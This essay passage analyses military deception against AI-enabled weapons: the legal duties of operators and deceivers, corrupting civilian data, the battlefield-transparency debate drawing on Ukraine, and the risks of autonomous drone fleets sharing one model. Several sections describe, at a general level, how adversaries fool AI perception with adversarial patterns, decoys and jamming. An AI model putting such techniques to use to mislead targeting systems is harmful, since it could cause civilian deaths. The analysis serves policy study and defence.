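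An operator keeps his legal duties even when the enemy deceives him. Under Additional Protocol I, one side's violations never excuse the other from protecting civilians. Boothby reads the Protocol as requiring armies to do everything feasible to keep their weapons robust against known kinds of interference. The Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) reports that the Pentagon's manual now includes guidance on the presumption of civilian status and on feasible precautions to verify targets. An operator who has seen his software mistake buses for tanks would find it hard to defend another strike based only on the software's label.

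The deceiver and the operator can therefore both be responsible for the same passengers' deaths, the deceiver for causing the error and the operator for failing to guard against it. Kwik limits the operator's responsibility to deceptions the operator could have foreseen and identified. The Oslo Manual accepts that if two sides are fighting over control of a missile when it crashes into a town, it may be impossible to attribute responsibility to either.

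### Corrupting civilian data

An army could mislead an enemy's AI by corrupting a civilian database, without touching a weapon. In *Twenty years on*, Gisel, Rodenhäuser and Dörmann (2020) say that one of the main legal debates of the past decade is whether civilian data has the same protection as civilian objects. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought an object had to be visible and tangible, which excludes data. A minority found it absurd that an army could delete important data with impunity, however severe the consequences.

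States seem to have moved towards the minority view. ComplexDiscovery's *When hacktivists join the fight* discusses hackers who erase a country's birth records and their backups. Most published state positions support a reading under which this is a prohibited attack on a civilian object.

The law is less clear about corrupting records than about erasing them. An army that adds false shipments to a freight database leaves the real entries in place, and misinformation is a lawful ruse. But if the army can foresee that the false entries will send a hospital's medicines to the wrong place and that patients will die, the act meets Kwik's test for an attack, whether or not data legally counts as an object. If the harm is less serious, the army must still take constant care to spare civilians. Medical units' own computer systems have stronger protection, and Price notes that combatants must generally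 respect and protect them.

*Scenario 15* of the Cyber Law Toolkit shows how a false message can fall outside the ban on perfidy. In one incident, a state hacks a Red Cross phone app and announces that aid workers will hand out supplies beside a bridge. Thousands of civilians block the bridge, enemy reinforcements can't cross, and soldiers on the far side die. The Toolkit concludes that this is not perfidy because the message betrayed the trust of civilians, not of an adversary. The hackers probably still broke the law by using the name of the Red Cross.

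## Battlefield transparency and the case for and against relying on autonomy

The law permits many ruses, but they don't work against an enemy who sees everything. Some soldiers and analysts think that cheap drones, satellites and AI have nearly made it possible to see everything on the battlefield, which they call battlefield transparency. Garnier and Néron-Bancel (2024), in *At the Other Side of the Hill*, define it as the ability to build and use a nearly live picture of an area by linking many sensors to computers and weapons.

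### The claim that nothing can hide

*Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) disputes the American admiral Bill Owens's prediction, made around 2000, that US commanders would soon see "everything of military significance in the combat zone". It also disputes a Foreign Affairs essay's claim that new sensors would leave "nowhere to hide". Jack Watling, of the British defence institute RUSI, makes a more careful claim than Owens or the essay. He says in The Independent's *How to fight in ‘hell’* (2025) that pervasive sensors have made surprise difficult. The article's own summary, that an unexpected attack is almost impossible, goes further than he does.

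The war in Ukraine provides strong evidence that movement near the front is deadly. In May 2022, a Ukrainian drone found where a Russian battalion was going to cross the Donets River. Artillery then destroyed the battalion, which lost more than 70 armoured vehicles and almost 500 soldiers, according to Garnier and Néron-Bancel. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) reports that by May 2026, drones made any movement within 15 to 25 km of the front dangerous, and neither side could mass troops or heavy equipment within 30 km of it. Russian attacks mostly consisted of one to three infantrymen slipping forward under cover.

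The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) describes a Ukrainian soldier whose tank stays under webbing and serves as little more than a fixed gun.

### The claim that more sensors help deceivers

Geist and Blumenthal argue that AI could help those who hide at least as much as those who search. A deceiver knows the truth about his own forces and can model them in detail, while the searcher works from noisy, incomplete and possibly false data. They expect armies to build "fog of war machines", programs that plan deception automatically.

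The RAND study *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) also recommends using AI for deception. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the software envisaged in the study would direct decoys, generate false radio traffic and time movements for gaps in satellite coverage.

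ScienceBlog adds the mathematical argument that combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", meaning that no known method solves every case quickly as the problem grows. If two sensors each detect the same 10 vehicles, there are 3.6 million ways to pair their detections. A third sensor raises this to about 13 trillion combinations. But the argument applies only to exact answers in the worst cases. Tracking software can usually find a good approximate answer, since it can rule out any pair of detections that are kilometres apart. The difficulty helps a deceiver only if he makes many false combinations plausible, for example by placing decoys close to real vehicles.

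Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, cite Jones's Lemma, an older rule that supports both sides of the dispute. It is named after R. V. Jones, the British scientist who worked against the German radio beams. The rule holds that deception gets harder as the victim gains more channels of information, but that the victim is more likely to believe it if the deceiver controls many of those channels. If each channel outside the deceiver's control has an independent 20 percent chance of exposing a false brigade, the deception survives three such channels 51 percent of the time and ten such channels 11 percent of the time.

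More sensing helps a deceiver only if he can feed false information to the new sensors, and planting false posts on social media is much easier than fooling a radar satellite.

Ryan and Singer describe how Ukrainian forces used sound to deceive Russian soldiers near Lyptsi in December 2024. Drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines that played recorded Ukrainian voices, to make it seem that Ukrainian soldiers were there. Dozens of ground robots, supported by drones, then attacked an unexpected position and took a section of trench without any soldier crossing the line. The voices may have helped, but the Russians were also facing a kind of attack they had never seen.

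### Surprise at Kursk and at Russian air bases

On 6 August 2024, Ukraine invaded Russia's Kursk region and achieved "almost total surprise" (Bielieskov, 2024, *Ukraine’s Kursk offensive proves surprise is still possible in modern war*). Within 18 days, Ukrainian forces held about 1,270 square kilometres.

*How Ukraine Overcame the Transparent Battlefield to Achieve Operational Surprise in Kursk* (Boyer and Becker, 2024), an analysis for the US Army, credits Ukraine's surprise to both secrecy and false information. Only a few senior officers took part in the planning, and the troops learned of the attack hours before it began. Ukrainian leaders said they could not mount an offensive before spring 2025. The army also announced that its 61st Mechanized Brigade was going to Vovchansk, in another sector. When the brigade was told it would enter Russia, some of its senior officers thought that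 was the bluff.

Ukraine also limited what Russia could see by shooting down reconnaissance drones, jamming communications, and attacking a quiet sector where poorly trained conscripts had few sensors. The surprise at Kursk is therefore weak evidence against the claim that the busiest parts of the front are transparent.

Poor Russian judgement was part of the failure. Mick Ryan, writing for the Lowy Institute, argues that Russia underestimated an enemy who was studying it. In the blog post *Surprise is Achieved in the Commander's Mind*, bjdunn61 goes further and claims that Ukraine didn't really hide its preparations. The post quotes an account of captured documents in which Russian units in Kursk had warned their superiors of a possible incursion since late 2023. But a commander can't tell when to act from a warning repeated for more than seven months, and the documents don't show that the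 units saw this particular attack coming.

The surprise also wore off. By early 2025 Russia had gathered about 78,000 troops to drive out a force that had started with about 11,000, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

In 2025 Ukraine surprised Russia again with Operation Spiderweb, a drone raid on air bases thousands of miles away. Singer (2025), in *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn't Ready*, reports that small drones hidden in tractor-trailers blew up a dozen of Russia's most valuable aircraft. More cameras along the roads would mostly have recorded ordinary-looking trucks.

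### Being seen, recognised and understood

The two sides of the transparency dispute often mean different things by "hiding". A sensor can detect an object without anyone identifying it, and an analyst can identify it without knowing how the enemy intends to use it.

| Case | Seen | Recognised | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donets crossing, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fake Patriot battery in Ukraine | Yes | No, taken for a real one | No |
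| Lorries in the 2025 raid | Probably | Only as lorries | No |
| Preparations for Kursk, 2024 | Probably in part | Unclear | No |

The Modern War Institute's *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day* gives the example of Cannae in 216 BC, where Hannibal destroyed a Roman army that could see nearly all of his forces but misread his plan.

Suppose an army has a 90 percent chance of seeing an enemy's preparations, an 80 percent chance of recognising what it has seen, and a 50 percent chance of understanding the plan. It will foresee the attack 36 percent of the time. Better sensors that raise the chance of seeing the preparations to 99 percent would raise the chance of foreseeing the attack to only about 40 percent. With the original sensors, raising the chance of understanding the plan from 50 to 70 percent would raise the chance of foreseeing the attack to about 50 percent.

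A drone can hunt trucks without information about where they are going, so it benefits fully from better sensors. This explains how movement near the front can be so deadly while armies still achieve surprise. Garnier and Néron-Bancel similarly conclude that transparency has the advantage in the physical world and opacity has it in people's understanding. In the Modern War Institute's *Deceive or Die*, the American officer Charlie Phelps also argues that forces can hide their purpose even where they can't hide their presence. Small Wars Journal's *Train to Lie* (2026) argues that small units can no longer rely on hiding and must learn to deceive.

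Armies can also blind each other temporarily. Garnier and Néron-Bancel propose "corridors of opacity", places and periods in which an attacker suppresses enemy sensors and then moves fast. Ukraine did something similar in March 2026, when its armoured vehicles got 19 km behind previously observed Russian positions. The Institute for the Study of War credits better planning, strikes on Russian air defences and supplies, and temporary control of the air by Ukrainian drones. Russia had also lost access to the Starlink satellite network. Neither side could yet manoeuvre with large formations, so the front was still far from opaque.

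### The argument against heavy reliance on autonomy

As machines get better at recognition, armies are more tempted to let them act alone. One argument against relying heavily on them is that enemies will attack their perception in ways that testers can't fully predict. An army copies the same model to a whole fleet, so one flaw can affect every drone at once. Jamming then cuts off the operators who might have noticed the flaw, so the enemy could choose when the fleet fails.

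Enemies will certainly try to fool military AI, and Defense One reports that the Chinese army is teaching troops to "fight the model as much as the soldier". Their success is much less certain, since RAND's calculated patches stopped working when a drone flew higher. Nets and decoys have a better record, and an enemy can use them without knowing anything about the model.

AI failures are hard to foresee. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American policy group ARI, notes that older automated weapons also caused tragic accidents, but investigators could afterwards follow the system's logic. Newer models are "trained, not programmed", and their behaviour outside the conditions of their training cannot be reliably predicted.

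Even a long series of successful tests doesn't prove that a weapon is reliable. A weapon with a 1 percent failure rate would pass 300 independent tests in a row about 5 percent of the time. Test results are also weak evidence about conditions the tests didn't include, and an enemy will look for those conditions, as the programs that beat KataGo at Go did. Testing is more informative for a narrow task, such as recognising ships on open water. ARI itself accepts that there is a serious case for military autonomy.

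### The effect of a shared flaw

Suppose an army sends 100 drones, each with a 20 percent chance of being fooled. If they fail independently, the army loses 20 on average and usually between 12 and 28. The chance of losing more than half is less than one in a billion.

Now suppose all 100 drones carry the same model, and there is a 20 percent chance that the enemy has found a trick that fools it every time. The average loss is still 20 drones, but the army now has a one-in-five chance of losing all 100 and otherwise loses none.

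Whether independent failures or a shared flaw is worse depends on the mission. If 60 drones have to get through, independent failures almost guarantee success, while the shared flaw reduces the chance to 80 percent. If 90 have to get through, the shared flaw is better, because with independent failures the mission would succeed less than 1 percent of the time. Most commanders would still prefer a predictable loss to a one-in-five chance of losing every drone.

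Real fleets fall between these extremes. Drones running the same AI model approach from different heights and angles, so a pattern that fools one may not fool the next. But drones running different models can still fail together, because an altered image that fools one network often fools others.

### Jammed links

In the Atlantic Council report *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) argues that American forces should expect poor or nonexistent connections in most future operations. Autonomous systems could keep track of a target after losing contact with their operator. Companies including the defence contractor Leidos supported the report, though the Atlantic Council says it kept control of the content. Jamming in Ukraine is separate evidence for the report's main assumption, that connections will be unreliable.

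Jamming cuts a self-guided drone off from the person who might notice an error, but it can disable a remotely piloted drone completely. CSIS estimated that drones in Ukraine succeeded 10 to 20 percent of the time without self-guidance and 70 to 80 percent of the time with it. Using the middle of each range, an enemy who fooled one in five self-guided drones would lower their success rate from 75 to 60 percent, still four times the 15 percent rate of drones without self-guidance. The enemy would have to fool four in five to cancel the advantage.

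This is a strong reply, but it applies to drones whose target a person has already chosen. It also covers only successful strikes, leaving out the harm that failures can cause. A piloted drone that loses its link usually crashes, while a drone that picks its own target may hit a civilian bus. Another option is a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable, which Ryan and Singer mention among the war's innovations. An enemy can't jam the cable by radio, so the operator stays in control, but the drone can fly only as far as the cable reaches.

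### Human error, software updates and cheap mistakes

Removing AI wouldn't remove deception, because people are easily deceived too. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), another Atlantic Council report, drew on interviews and an expert workshop. It found that humans are the most vulnerable part of a military AI system, ahead of data, algorithms and computing power. This finding is expert judgement rather than measurement, and it covers phishing and loss of skills as well as battlefield deception.

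People can also share a flaw. If a high command is convinced that no attack is coming, units along the whole border may be unprepared, as the Russians were in Kursk. Human judgement protects against a shared error only if people can form different opinions and act on them.

Kunertova also found that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks, though the consequences grow as armies depend on it more. This is reasonable for stolen files, corrupted data and damaged cables, but less convincing for adversarial examples, which don't depend on a coding error. The disagreement is partly about how broadly to define a "kind" of vulnerability. She is surely right that the same attack does more harm if nobody can work without the software.

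Developers can often correct software within days, but retraining thousands of people takes much longer. Fast correction helps most in a long war. A trick that works for five days before an update stops it is effective for less than 1 percent of a two-year war but for half of a ten-day campaign.

Armies can limit the damage by using autonomy where mistakes do little harm. A program that sorts video for analysts may waste their time, and a supply robot may stop at a harmless shadow, but neither mistake kills anyone. The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* reports that American systems are still mostly narrow applications that help people process data, and that drones still need considerable pilot involvement.

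However, if restricting autonomy means that each drone needs its own pilot, an army can fly only as many drones at once as it has trained pilots. This limit matters because drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

### Mixed fleets

Those who fear a shared flaw would mix different models in the same fleet. The table assumes that each model has a separate 20 percent chance of being fooled completely, so the average loss is always 20 drones in 100.

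| Fleet | Chance of losing at least half | Chance of losing all |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 20% | 20% |
| Two models, 50 drones each | 36% | 4% |
| Four models, 25 drones each | 18% | 0.2% |
| Ten models, 10 drones each | 3% | Almost zero |

Using two models instead of one makes total loss much less likely but increases the chance of losing half. The benefit is smaller than in the table if the models learned from the same pictures. Each extra model also needs its own tests and updates, which slows the corrections that supporters of autonomy rely on.

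Mixing self-guided and radio-controlled drones is probably more useful than mixing detection models. A painted pattern may fool the self-guided drones, and a jammer may stop the radio-controlled ones, but neither would stop both. Planners have less reason to pay for this variety if they believe sensors will soon find everything. If they expect deception to keep pace, they should also mix the sensors, because two different models may both misclassify a decoy when their only input is the same video.

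### Fallback modes

A fallback mode is what a system does when it loses its link or can't trust its data. Supporters of autonomy would usually let a drone continue, since otherwise the enemy could stop it just by jamming. Sceptics would have it abort, since it might strike the wrong target. The better choice depends on the task. A drone might continue towards a warship that a person has already identified, but abandon a search for vehicles in a town. An enemy who learns the rule can exploit it, so planners may want to vary the route a drone takes home after aborting.

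Kunertova recommends that command posts keep backup systems that staff have rehearsed, and that they run exercises with ambiguous data and damaged sensors. Troops should learn to question AI output without slowing down. She also warns that outside interference can be hard to tell from an ordinary malfunction. Staff therefore need a way to work while they find out which it is.

### Confidence before a war

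In one of Kunertova's scenarios, leaders overestimate what AI will soon do, so they race for advantages that don't exist. Peacetime exercises can encourage this mistake. A fleet with a hidden flaw may succeed in every exercise until somebody tries the right trick, and an enemy who knows the trick will keep it secret. A hundred successes show that the fleet works under exercise conditions, but they barely reduce the chance that such a trick exists.

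A government that believes the battlefield is transparent can also become too bold. Garnier and Néron-Bancel warn that better information may increase the temptation to strike first. Geist and Blumenthal worry instead that deception could become so effective that states can no longer judge the balance of power and feel permanently insecure. A government could face both problems at once if it can count the enemy's launchers but can't tell whether its own software would recognise them in a war.

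Kunertova advises NATO to show that it can withstand attacks while keeping the workings of its AI secret. Secrecy makes attacks harder to design, but it could lead an enemy to underestimate NATO and start a war. Daniels wants soldiers to have "earned confidence" in AI, based on tests under conditions that weren't in its training. Governments could apply the same standard by asking what their forces would do if the autonomous fleet failed in the first week, and holding an exercise without the fleet.
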